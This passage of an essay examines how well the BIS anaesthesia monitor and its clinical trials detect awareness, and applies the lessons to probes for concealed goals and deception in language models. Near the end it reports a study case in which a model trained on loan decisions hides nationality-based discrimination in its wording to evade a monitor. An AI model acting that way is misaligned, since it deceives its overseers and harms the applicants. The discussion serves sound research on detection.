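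BIS reflects brain activity as well as muscle activity. Slow waves and burst suppression come from the brain, and the median readings in the ten paralysed volunteers were above the range for general anaesthesia. Relaxants also seem to make little difference once a patient is deeply anaesthetised, when the forehead muscles are already nearly inactive. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* cites two studies in which the relaxant mivacurium had little or no effect on BIS in people already at 40 to 50 under propofol. The error is largest in people who are awake or nearly awake, the patients an anaesthetist most needs to notice.

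The same article disputes that the algorithm depends on muscle, because Connor's reconstruction gives no sign that the designers used muscle activity deliberately. But a formula that relies on a frequency band full of muscle activity will respond to muscle even if the designers didn't intend it to. Lersch and colleagues use Connor's findings to explain why BIS rises with muscle activity and falls after muscle relaxants.

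Researchers have also seen BIS rise as muscle activity returns. In *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2019) studied 57 patients at the end of surgery, holding the anaesthetic gas steady while giving drugs that reverse paralysis. Median BIS rose from 40–42 to 52–61, depending on the drug, and the number of patients with a BIS above 60 rose from none to 27. Returning muscle signals could explain the rise, but so could real arousal, because working muscles send signals back to the brain. Kim and colleagues could not tell which was responsible and had no independent check on whether the patients were conscious.

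### Patients and volunteers who could answer

The cuff that Schuller's volunteers wore comes from the isolated forearm technique, which checks for awareness during real operations. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before giving the muscle relaxant, so the drug does not reach the forearm. A patient who is aware of the surroundings can then squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when asked. This label is available immediately and does not depend on memory, unlike the delayed reports used to calibrate PCI.

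*General Anesthesia*, a review of anaesthesia as a tool for studying consciousness, cites a response rate of 5% just after doctors insert the breathing tube, and a higher rate in younger patients. *Depth of anaesthesia monitoring*, a chapter of a national audit by Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists, describes a study in which most such episodes of wakefulness occurred without sweating, tears, or a rise in heart rate or blood pressure.

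BIS has not reliably filled the gap. Schuller and Ly cite several studies in which readings from responsive and unresponsive people overlapped heavily. In one, 40 surgical patients were asked every 30 seconds to squeeze a hand as anaesthesia began, during paralysis with one forearm isolated, and as the anaesthesia wore off. BIS had an AUROC below 0.70, compared with at least 0.885 in the calibration study. Paralysis is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference. These patients also received an opioid, and many readings were taken near the loss or return of consciousness. BIS averages its signal over 30 to 60 seconds, so it lags behind quick changes.

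Some results are more favourable to BIS. Kang, Scott and colleagues, in *Changes of BIS and AEPex at the return of consciousness*, refer to earlier work in which BIS could predict the return of consciousness in completely paralysed patients. This is compatible with the awake experiments, because paralysis can lower awake people's readings and still leave them higher, on average, than those of anaesthetised people.

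A hand squeeze is also an imperfect label. Lersch and colleagues caution against equating it with intraoperative awareness, which requires the patient to remember the episode. A patient who does not squeeze may be unconscious, or may be dreaming and unaware of the request.

Wehrman, Schuller and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state*, distinguished between those last two possibilities. They gave 70 volunteers propofol or the sedative dexmedetomidine, woke them at intervals and asked what they had just been experiencing. They calculated BIS from 1,381 EEG recordings.

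| State | Mean BIS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Awake before the drug | 95.1 | 3.5 |
| On the drug, aware of surroundings | 84.0 | 10.9 |
| On the drug, having an experience but unaware of surroundings | 70.0 | 16.9 |
| Unconscious | 68.1 | 16.1 |

BIS distinguished people who were aware of their surroundings from the other two groups on the drugs with 86% accuracy. It distinguished disconnected experience, such as dreaming, from unconsciousness with 74% accuracy. The mean scores for these last two states are only two points apart and the spreads are wide, so the score can have contributed little to that accuracy. The 74% may mostly reflect one state being more common than the other in the recordings.

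Wehrman and colleagues calculated the scores with openibis, a reconstruction of the monitor's algorithm. Its readings can differ from a real monitor's by ten points or more, which may explain some of the spread, but random error would not move the two means closer together. The calibration study had labelled people by whether they responded to speech, which would put a dreamer and an unconscious person in the same category.

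### Ketamine and nitrous oxide

BIS tracks the EEG changes typical of propofol and of gases such as isoflurane, in which fast activity falls, slow waves grow and finally the signal goes flat in stretches (burst suppression). Ketamine can increase fast activity instead, as nitrous oxide often does, and neither causes burst suppression on its own. A formula that counts fast activity as a sign of wakefulness therefore tends to give scores that are too high. Al-Kadi, Reaz and Ali (2013), in *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia*, note that with these drugs BIS may rise or stay the same even when the patient is unconscious.

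A high BIS reading is less clearly wrong with ketamine, because an unresponsive person may be dreaming. The reading is an error if BIS is meant to indicate whether a patient will respond, but it may be correct if BIS is meant to indicate whether the patient is having any experience. Even then it would be correct only by luck, since nobody calibrated BIS to detect dreams.

### Correcting for known errors

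Many anaesthetists would reply that they don't rely on the number alone. They know which drugs they have given and can discount a reading that those drugs distort. Lersch and colleagues describe a patient having cataract surgery whose score on Narcotrend, a competing monitor, had fallen below 20 but rose above 60 after a dose of ketamine. The doctors judged that he was still adequately anaesthetised, and the operation went smoothly.

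Schuller and Ly, among the sharpest critics of these monitors, still recommend using them in this informed way, but advise against cutting the dose just because the index is low. An anaesthetist should give standard doses with a safety margin, treat an unexpected reading as an alarm, and look at the raw EEG before acting on it. The raw EEG of the paralysed volunteers still looked awake, so someone trained to read it could have caught the error.

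This is a reasonable defence of BIS as one source of information among several, but it depends on knowing about the distortion. Hospitals had used BIS for about seven years before Messner's team published their experiment. Knowing the size of the distortion also helps, but there is no dependable figure to subtract for muscle relaxants. The lowest readings in Messner's three volunteers differed by as much as 55 points, and no manufacturer has claimed to have calibrated its monitor on paralysed people.

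*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* defends BIS on different grounds, arguing that it has reduced awareness in several surgical trials that allowed muscle relaxants. The paper still calls for a new trial in which every patient stays deeply paralysed from the start of anaesthesia until waking, and only some have BIS monitoring.

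## Randomised trials of the bispectral index against awareness in surgery

Experiments on volunteers test whether a BIS reading is accurate, while randomised trials test whether acting on the reading prevents intraoperative awareness, meaning consciousness during surgery that the patient later remembers. Researchers randomly assign patients to BIS-guided anaesthesia or to another way of choosing the dose, then interview them after surgery and count those who remember being awake.

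A monitor's performance in such a trial depends on more than its accuracy. BIS prevents a case of awareness only if the score rises in time, the anaesthetist responds, and nothing else would have prompted the same response. Even an accurate monitor may not help if a cheaper instrument already gives the same warning. Inaccurate scores could still prevent awareness if using the monitor makes anaesthetists more watchful, or if the scores are too high and lead them to give larger doses.

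### Trials against routine care

B-Aware (2004), the first large trial, enrolled 2,463 adults at high risk of awareness. Nearly half were having heart surgery, and almost all received muscle relaxants. In one group, anaesthetists adjusted the dose to keep BIS between 40 and 60. In the other, the monitor stayed off and they relied as usual on signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. Interviewers who did not know a patient's group asked about memories of the operation up to three times over the next 30 days. Three anaesthetists, who also did not know the group, then decided which reports were genuine.

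Eleven patients in the routine-care group (0.91% of those interviewed) and two in the BIS group (0.17%) had confirmed awareness during surgery. The risk was 82% lower in the BIS group, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 17% to 98%.

The result was fragile because there were only 13 cases in total. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if BIS had no effect, was 0.022. One more case in the BIS group would have raised it to about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance. The result also depended on the judgments of the three anaesthetists, who classified another 20 reports from the BIS group and 16 from the routine-care group as possible awareness. When confirmed and possible cases were counted together, the groups did not differ significantly (22 with BIS, 27 with routine care). Most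 of the unconfirmed reports described vivid dreams unrelated to the surgery, so excluding them was probably reasonable.

Patients in the BIS group received slightly lower doses of some drugs. If monitoring prevented awareness, it probably did so by prompting extra anaesthetic at the right moments, not by raising the dose throughout. Two patients in the BIS group were still aware during surgery. One had a score of 79 to 82 at the time, which should have been a clear warning. The other heard voices and the saw cutting through the breastbone while the score was 55 to 59, inside the recommended range.

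The other large trial comparing BIS monitoring with routine care, *Bispectral index monitoring prevent awareness during total intravenous anesthesia* (2011), took place in China. Total intravenous anaesthesia uses only injected drugs, usually propofol, and about 1% of Chinese patients who received it had reported awareness. The researchers confirmed awareness in 4 of 2,919 patients monitored with BIS and 15 of 2,309 given routine care, a 79% lower rate with BIS.

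The unequal group sizes are a warning sign, because tossing a fair coin for each patient would almost never produce such an uneven split. Lewis, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) reviewed 52 BIS trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, in *Bispectral index for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery in adults*. They judged the Chinese trial to be at high risk of bias, both in how the researchers assigned patients and in how many they lost from the analysis.

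### Trials against alarms on exhaled gas

Most general anaesthesia uses gases that the patient inhales. A sensor in the breathing circuit measures how much gas comes back out at the end of each breath, which indicates roughly how much is reaching the brain. Doctors express the result as a fraction of the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin.

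Avidan, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index*, compared BIS with exhaled-gas monitoring in the B-Unaware trial. They randomly assigned 2,000 high-risk patients to a BIS target of 40 to 60 or an exhaled-gas target of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC. Two patients in each group had definite awareness. BIS made little difference to the average gas concentration, which was 0.81 MAC with BIS and 0.82 without.

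The choice of comparator was deliberate. In the Washington University in St. Louis announcement *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness*, the investigator Alex Evers described B-Aware as "like having a control group that got no treatment". Scott Kelley, medical director of the company that made BIS, used the same difference to defend the monitor. He argued, according to Citeline's trade news report *Anesthesia awareness*, that B-Unaware had failed to reproduce the earlier benefit because its control group had gas monitoring instead of standard care. Kelley, Manberg and Sigl (2008) added in a letter to the journal that the trial had confirmed an awareness rate of 0.2% with BIS in high-risk patients, the same rate as before.

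Both sides could be right, because they were answering different questions. B-Aware is the more relevant trial for a hospital that would otherwise rely on heart rate and blood pressure. A hospital that already measures exhaled anaesthetic gas needs to know what BIS would add. Similarly, researchers testing a probe for lying can compare it with no monitoring, or with a second language model that reads only the transcript.

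B-Unaware was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either method, so its investigators organised a larger trial, BAG-RECALL. In *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial*, Avidan, Palanca and colleagues (2009) wrote that hospitals had widely adopted depth monitors despite conflicting trials and a "lack of incisive validation". The 2011 results were in the opposite direction to B-Aware's, with definite awareness in 7 of 2,861 patients with BIS and 2 of 2,852 with gas alarms.

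Five of those nine patients had neither a BIS above 60 nor a gas level below 0.7 MAC, so neither low-dose alarm would have identified them. A BIS alarm would also have missed the two aware patients in B-Unaware's gas group. The researchers recorded these patients' BIS without showing it to the anaesthetist, and according to the university's announcement, both patients' values were in the range that is supposed to prevent awareness.

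The figure of 4 in 9 from BAG-RECALL understates the combined sensitivity of the two alarms. When an alarm sounded and the anaesthetist responded in time, there was no case of awareness to count, so the cases that remained were disproportionately those the alarms had missed. This complicates any attempt to estimate a monitor's accuracy from patients whose treatment depended on it. The five missed cases do show that a score in the recommended range does not guarantee that a patient is unaware.

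Part of the problem may be the lag in BIS, which can last a minute according to *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness*, WashU's announcement of the BAG-RECALL results. A patient could hear a conversation and form a memory of it in that time.

The largest trial, the Michigan Awareness Control Study, dropped the restriction to high-risk patients. In *Prevention of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall in an unselected surgical population*, Mashour, Shanks and colleagues (2012) report randomly assigning surgical cases at three hospitals to electronic alerts based on either BIS or anaesthetic concentration. They found 8 definite cases of awareness among 9,460 patients with BIS alerts and 11 among 9,376 with concentration alerts, and stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a difference.

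| Trial | Patients | Comparator | Definite cases with BIS | Definite cases with comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware (2004) | High risk | Routine care | 2 (0.17%) | 11 (0.91%) |
| Chinese intravenous trial (2011) | Unselected | Routine care | 4 (0.14%) | 15 (0.65%) |
| B-Unaware (2008) | High risk | Exhaled gas | 2 (0.21%) | 2 (0.21%) |
| BAG-RECALL (2011) | High risk | Exhaled gas | 7 (0.24%) | 2 (0.07%) |
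| Michigan (2012) | Unselected | Anaesthetic concentration | 8 (0.08%) | 11 (0.12%) |

### Why thousands of patients are not enough

The precision of these trials depends mainly on the number of cases of awareness, not the number of patients. BAG-RECALL enrolled about 6,000 people and found nine definite cases. If BIS and gas alarms were equally good, each case would be about as likely to occur in one group as in the other, and nine cases would split 7 to 2, or more unevenly, about 18% of the time.

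The 95% confidence interval for BAG-RECALL runs from 0.03 percentage points fewer cases of awareness with BIS to 0.38 points more. These differences are substantial relative to the gas group's rate of 0.07%. The trial gives no good evidence that BIS is better than gas alarms, and only weak evidence that it is worse.

Detecting a plausible difference between methods would require a very large trial. If one method leaves 2 cases of awareness per 1,000 patients and another leaves 1, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. B-Aware needed far fewer because it was designed to detect a tenfold reduction, from 1% to 0.1%.

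The rarity of awareness also affects whether the monitor is worth buying. B-Aware's figures imply that using BIS on 138 high-risk patients prevents one case. Mashour, Tremper and Avidan (2009) point out in *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness Control Study"* that the number would be much higher among surgical patients in general, of whom 1 or 2 in 1,000 experience awareness. Even if BIS still reduced the risk by 82%, it would have to be used on roughly 600 to 1,200 patients to prevent one case. At the price reported in B-Aware, 16 US dollars per operation, preventing one case would cost about 10,000 to 20,000 dollars, compared with 2,200 dollars in high-risk patients.

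### Pooling the trials

Lewis and colleagues analysed the two comparators separately. Across 27 trials with 9,765 patients, BIS reduced awareness from about nine cases per 1,000 to three compared with clinical signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of awareness in the two groups, was 0.36 (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.60). A value below 1 favours BIS.

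Across five trials with 26,572 patients, BIS had no detectable advantage over exhaled-gas monitoring. The odds ratio was 1.13, and its interval of 0.56 to 2.26 covers anything from nearly halving the odds of awareness to more than doubling them. Nearly all the data came from B-Unaware, BAG-RECALL and Michigan, which together found 17 definite cases of awareness with BIS and 15 without.

The benefit over clinical signs is less secure than its interval suggests. Only 5 of the 27 trials had any cases of awareness, and the two large ones largely determine the estimate. When Lewis and colleagues kept only the 14 trials with sound randomisation, which excluded the Chinese trial, the odds ratio became 0.60, with an interval of 0.29 to 1.23 that included 1, or no effect. They rated the evidence for both comparisons as low certainty, partly because anaesthetists always knew which method they were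 using and might have changed their practice in other ways.

An earlier review, Cochrane's *Methods to prevent people waking during surgery and remembering surgical events* (2016), combined trials with different comparators. Across its nine trials of depth monitors, in which most patients came from BIS trials, the odds ratio was 0.98, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.62. This figure averages an apparent benefit over routine care with a lack of benefit over gas alarms, so it depends on how many trials of each kind there are and doesn't show that depth monitors have no effect.

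Equal results for BIS and gas alarms could mean that both prevent awareness or that neither does. Mashour, Shanks and colleagues have some evidence that BIS prevents awareness. Patients who had BIS alerts had 4.7 times fewer definite or possible cases than a group who received no intervention. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers chose the comparison after the fact and had not randomly assigned anyone to go without alerts.

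It is also unclear how much BIS itself contributed. In an editorial on the trial, *Bispectral Index versus Minimum Alveolar Concentration for Prevention of Intraoperative Awareness*, Memtsoudis and Liu (2012) suggest that the automatic alerts, which were used in both groups, may have been the important component. If so, almost any reasonable measure of anaesthetic depth might have worked about as well, provided the software drew attention to worrying values. They also question whether BIS is worth its extra cost.

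### Awareness that patients forget

All these trials counted only the awareness that patients remembered after surgery. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Practice advisory for intraoperative awareness and brain function monitoring*, many anaesthetics block memory at concentrations well below those needed to remove consciousness. A patient can therefore be awake during surgery, forget it and be recorded as unaware.

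It is probably common for patients to be conscious under anaesthesia and not report it afterwards. About 5% of patients respond in isolated forearm tests just after doctors insert the breathing tube, but only 0.1% to 0.2% of surgical patients later report awareness. The two figures do not measure the same thing, since the responses may come from brief episodes before surgery begins, but the gap is large enough to suggest that interviews miss most episodes of consciousness.

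Forgetting is less of a problem in a randomised trial than it would be in a calibration study. If patients in both groups forget equally often, the trial loses cases from each and becomes less precise, but it does not favour either method. The comparison becomes misleading when one group receives more of a memory-blocking drug such as midazolam. In B-Aware, the routine-care group received slightly more midazolam, which would tend to hide cases in that group, so the difference cannot explain why the BIS group had fewer cases.

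Measuring awareness by what patients remember is a more serious problem when testing the drugs themselves. The 2016 Cochrane review found that benzodiazepines, the class of sedatives that includes midazolam, reduced awareness compared with placebo, but counting memories cannot show whether the drugs kept patients unconscious or stopped them from remembering that they were awake.

Even when patients remember being aware, a single interview can miss it. In B-Aware, two patients denied any awareness at the first two interviews and described it only at 30 days. Another said at the first interview that they had heard the saw, but did not mention it at either later one. The method of asking also matters. *Assessment of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall* (Mashour, Kent and colleagues, 2013) compared a structured interview about a month after surgery with a hospital's routine quality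 checks on the day after. The interviews identified 19 cases among 18,847 patients (0.1%), compared with a rate of 0.02% from the routine checks.

A large trial can therefore find no cases of awareness because it didn't use structured interviews. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, a 2026 article on benzodiazepines and awareness, describes a trial of 19,768 patients in which nobody in either group spontaneously reported awareness. At the usual rate of 1 or 2 per 1,000, structured interviews would have found about 20 to 40 cases.

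### Where BIS may still help

None of these trials shows that BIS is uninformative. Lewis and colleagues found that patients opened their eyes about two minutes sooner after BIS-guided anaesthesia than after anaesthesia guided by clinical signs, and a useless reading would be unlikely to help anaesthetists avoid giving too much anaesthetic. In *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention*, Kumar, Ekka and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in 200 adults. Anaesthetists with BIS used 24% less of the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane and removed the breathing tube about three minutes sooner. No patient in either group had awareness, but with so few patients the true rate could still have been as high as 2% or 3%.

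BIS is most likely to prevent awareness during total intravenous anaesthesia, when there is no anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath to measure. The anaesthetist knows how much propofol the pump has delivered but cannot as easily measure how much is in the patient's body. The developers also calibrated BIS mainly on intravenous drugs, as the B-Unaware investigators acknowledged in discussing their trial's limitations.

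Lewis and colleagues found an odds ratio for awareness of 0.24 (interval 0.10 to 0.60) when BIS rather than clinical signs guided propofol anaesthesia. Most of the 5,784 patients in that analysis came from the Chinese trial, so that trial's uneven groups and lost patients weaken this result too.

These trials do not establish that BIS works with propofol and fails with gas, because they differed in comparator as well as type of drug. The large gas trials gave the control group an alarm, while the Chinese trial gave it routine care. In four small trials that compared BIS with clinical signs during anaesthesia with the gas isoflurane, the odds ratio was 0.58, with an interval of 0.26 to 1.28. This result is compatible with a benefit nearly as large as the one for propofol, or with no benefit.

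## The argument from known cases to unknown ones

BIS did well on its calibration volunteers but gave misleadingly low scores to people who were awake and paralysed, because they lacked the volunteers' muscle tone. Calibration can fail in other places too, and they are easier to find once the argument from a reference population to a target case is written out as premises:

1. The labels on the reference cases are right.
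2. The metric separates the reference cases that have the state from those that lack it.
3. The researchers fixed the cut-off before testing it on new cases.
4. The target cases resemble the reference cases in whatever drives the metric.
5. The target systems have not adapted to the metric.

If all five premises hold, a reading beyond the cut-off is good evidence about a target case, and users can expect roughly the error rates found in testing. A study's records show how well the metric separated the cases and when the researchers chose the cut-off. The others depend on knowledge from outside the study, and most of the disagreement is about them.

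### How anyone can know that the labels are right

In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, the philosopher Matthias Michel discusses the coordination problem, the problem of knowing whether a procedure measures what it is meant to. To learn how the height of a mercury column varies with temperature, we have to compare the two, but that seems to require a working thermometer. Researchers who check a brain index against people's reports have a similar problem, because they need a reason to trust the reports.

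Michel distinguishes accuracy from validity. An inaccurate instrument measures the right quantity badly, while an invalid one measures a different quantity, perhaps very precisely. His example is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people rate how clearly they saw something in four steps, from no experience to a clear image. Researchers treat the ratings as degrees of consciousness, but Michel argues that they may instead reflect how sharp and intense the image was. People who give higher ratings also do better at telling shapes apart, but a sharper image would improve both ratings and performance. A brain signal about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus also varies with the ratings. Some researchers have taken it as a correlate of consciousness, though if Michel is right, it may only be a correlate of clarity.

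A lie detector could be invalid in the same way. If every lie in a probe's training set came from a model told to play a dishonest character, the probe might learn to detect role-play, and it would still score perfectly on those examples. Adding more examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

Thermometer makers had to solve this problem without a trusted thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own private standard. The remedy was to use fixed points, events such as the boiling of water that always happen at the same temperature. But the makers then had to establish that the temperature really was the same each time. Even with agreed fixed points, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between them, as the NYU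 notes show with these readings in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers are perfect on the two reference cases and differ by up to 24 degrees elsewhere.

Scientists solved the problem gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes Chang's account of the process, which he calls epistemic iteration. Researchers start with a crude measure, use it to build a better one, and then use that to correct both the first measure and their idea of what they are measuring. They never find a starting point free of assumptions, but each round makes their theories and instruments fit together better.

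Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* explains how the first round of calibration worked for temperature. Early scientists compared thermoscopes, the forerunners of thermometers, with their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew that these sensations were often wrong, but had no reason to think they were wrong in most ordinary cases, so agreement was some evidence that a thermoscope worked. They could also identify some of the errors in sensation without a thermometer. Someone who holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, will feel the same water as hot and cold at once. The water cannot be both, so the sensation must be wrong. Thermoscopes did not have this problem, so scientists had a reason to trust thermoscopes over the sensations used to check them.

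Michel offers this history as a reply to sceptics such as the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, who argue that nobody can calibrate reports of experience because researchers accept no other valid sign of consciousness to compare them with. Michel thinks an imperfect sign is enough. Performance on a visual task is a good guide to whether people consciously see a large picture in plain view, so reports that agree with performance in such cases deserve some trust. Performance is a worse guide in blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage deny seeing objects that they can tell apart at better than chance. Michel gives more weight to the reports in that case, because people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

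Michel claims only that nothing about consciousness rules out such a calibration, not that anyone has completed one. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) finds his reply insufficient. It proposes looking for regularities across many measures and repeatedly asking what would best explain them.

AI researchers also have crude measures to start from, such as the belief checks that Hollinsworth, Cooney and their colleagues used. If a probe agreed with these in ordinary cases, that would be some reason to trust it. But the reply is weaker here than it was for temperature, because people had a lifetime of evidence that their sense of hot and cold was usually right, and nobody has a comparable record of correctly attributing beliefs to language models.

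### Calibrating on clear cases

Thermometers that agreed at the extremes disagreed in the middle, and medical tests can have a similar weakness. A test usually looks most accurate when researchers try it on people who are either very ill or perfectly healthy, and this inflated accuracy is called spectrum bias.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases lie on a continuum and people near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified. They simulated two populations, each with a disease prevalence of 20%. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when everyone fell on a single bell curve. Sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99% when the ill and the healthy formed two separate clusters, with fewer people near the cut-off.

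They also give an invented example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients at a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients at its orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures and 50% of the time based on the second's.

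The size of the bias in real studies is uncertain. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) analysed 487 studies of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls as in studies that recruited a single group of patients. But only five studies used the first design, and the confidence interval for the 4.9 figure runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes 1, the value for no inflation.

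Experimenters who create the state can cause spectrum bias by making it too strong. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises a laboratory study of police officers trained to recognise drug use. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers were less accurate at lower doses. The accuracy figures highlighted in the laboratory study came from volunteers who had taken three and six times the usual prescription.

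A researcher who builds a model organism chooses how strongly to train in the behaviour. A model trained on thousands of demonstrations of one behaviour may be a much clearer case than a model that picked up a similar behaviour by accident. Researchers can reduce this mismatch by including unclear cases. PCI's developers did this for consciousness by testing people who were dreaming or under ketamine, and conscious people with brain injuries. Demertzi and colleagues call this the best available approximation to unresponsive patients.

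AI researchers could also train copies of a model on fewer and fewer demonstrations until the behaviour barely appears, to find the point at which the metric stops detecting it.

### What a perfect score can establish

Even a varied reference population can leave considerable uncertainty if it is small. Suppose a metric makes errors at a true rate p. Its chance of making none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

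p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 150 cases, p is 0.0198, or about 2%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by n, known as the rule of three.

PCI made no errors in its reference population of 150 people, but it could still be wrong as much as about 2% of the time on similar people. This limit is slightly too low, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 150 people. It also combines false positives with false negatives, and only unconscious people provide evidence about false positives. If 50 of the 150 had been unconscious, a perfect score would still have been consistent with a false positive rate as high as 5.8%.

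The cases must also be independent. PCI's developers made 540 recordings, but several recordings from one person are not separate evidence about other people. Similarly, AuditBench's 56 models have only 14 behaviours between them. If a metric flagged all 56, the upper limit on its miss rate for similar models would be about 5% under the formula. If models with the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, 14 is a better count, and the limit rises to 19%. All 56 models are also versions of Llama, so they provide little evidence about how the metric would perform on other base models.

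An error rate of 2% can still make most alarms false when the state is as rare as intraoperative awareness. Suppose that 0.16% of surgical patients are aware, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. In 100,000 operations, the results would be:

| | Aware | Not aware |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 152 | 1,997 |
| No alarm | 8 | 97,843 |

Only 152 of the 2,149 alarms are correct, or about 7%. This would be hard to rule out in advance because, by the formula above, a monitor that raised no false alarms on 150 unaware patients could still have a specificity of only 98%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.15%, and establishing that would require testing about 2,000 unaware patients without a false alarm.

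A much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be right where the state is more common. If 15% of behaviourally unresponsive patients are conscious, as Demertzi and colleagues estimate, 89% of its alarms in that group would be right. A user therefore needs to know roughly how common the state is, and a reference population usually can't provide that figure. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* makes this point about any study that recruits people with and without a disease separately. Testing a monitor on model organisms has the same limitation, because their makers decide how many will have the behaviour. Nobody knows what share of ordinary models conceal a goal, so a user can't work out what share of alarms about concealed goals would be right.

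A metric that raises many false alarms can still help decide which cases to examine more closely. Demertzi and colleagues propose giving unresponsive patients a sequence of tests that starts with a sensitive one and ends with a demanding, highly specific one. If a second test as accurate as the monitor were applied to the 2,149 flagged patients, it would flag 144 of the aware ones and about 40 of the others, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. These figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two probes trained on the same activations might well be wrong about the same cases.

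### Fixing the cut-off on a different system

In the studies that Rutjes and colleagues analysed, choosing the cut-off after seeing the results raised the diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of 1.3, but the effect is unclear because the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.9. The safest approach is to apply a published cut-off unchanged to new cases, as the Moscow team did when it used PCI's on new patients.

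PCI has the same scale for every brain, so one hospital can use a cut-off of 0.31 that was set at another. Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, points out that a language model's activations are in arbitrary units that depend on its training. Researchers therefore cannot simply apply a probe trained on one model to an unrelated one, and have to train a new probe and set a new cut-off.

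Researchers can fix in advance the procedure for building a probe for a new model, including the training texts, the layer and the rule for choosing the cut-off. A successful test on several models would then be evidence for the procedure. Each new probe would still need checking on its own model, ideally with reference cases made from that model.

### Patients compared with models

The premise that target cases resemble reference cases is hard to test directly, because the state of the target cases is unknown. Researchers can instead check whether the same mechanism produces the readings in both. PCI's reference population included no brain-injured person known to be unconscious, so an injury might lower PCI for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

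*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain of unresponsive wakefulness syndrome patients* reports off-periods after a magnetic pulse in vegetative patients with low PCI. Off-periods are moments when neurons briefly fall silent, as they do in deep sleep. The complexity of the response stopped growing after an average of 197 milliseconds in these patients, compared with 272 in healthy people who were awake. It tended to stop earlier in patients whose off-period came earlier. This suggests that PCI is low in these patients for much the same reason as in sleeping volunteers, but it does not show that an injured brain with off-periods is unconscious.

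Comparing patients with volunteers is plausible because both have the same kind of brain. Van Rooyen cites Browning and Veit's argument that applying a human test to other species relies on similarities in structure, function and evolutionary history. Confidence is lower for more distantly related species, and machines have none of these similarities to people.

This is a strong objection to using a brain test on a language model, but a weaker one to calibrating a metric on one language model and using it on another. A fine-tuned copy usually has the same architecture as the original and very similar weights, so in some respects the two are more alike than any two people. But different mechanisms may still lead them to deny having a goal, and a metric could detect one mechanism and miss the other. Training a model to deny having a goal could produce a habit of denial, while a model that developed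 a goal without anyone intending it might deny it as part of a plan.

Models also allow experiments that are impossible with people. Researchers can run any number of copies of a model on the same input, then change one detail and run them again with no memory of the first attempt. Smith and colleagues recommend such variations for telling a conditioned response from strategic deception. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers could similarly tell a model that the user already knows the truth and see whether it still makes the false statement.

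Extra copies do not provide independent evidence about other models. Van Rooyen notes that a model with fixed weights is a single system that always computes the same activations for the same input. Running it on 10,000 prompts shows how it responds to prompts of that kind, not how other models would respond. Retraining models from scratch could produce a population more like a group of volunteers, but outside researchers cannot do this for a model that a company has already released.

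The greatest advantage of human volunteers is that researchers can usually trust them to report honestly. They may forget a dream, but they have little reason to hide one. A model may lie about a concealed goal or claim to have one it lacks, so researchers have to rely more on what they know about its training.

### Systems that adapt to the metric

Training can change a model in ways that defeat a monitor, whereas a patient's brain does not change to produce a better PCI reading. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it used the summary to make the decision. On the training data, favouring certain nationalities earned a higher reward, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more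 critical language, which let the second copy tell the groups apart without any explicit mention for the monitor to penalise.

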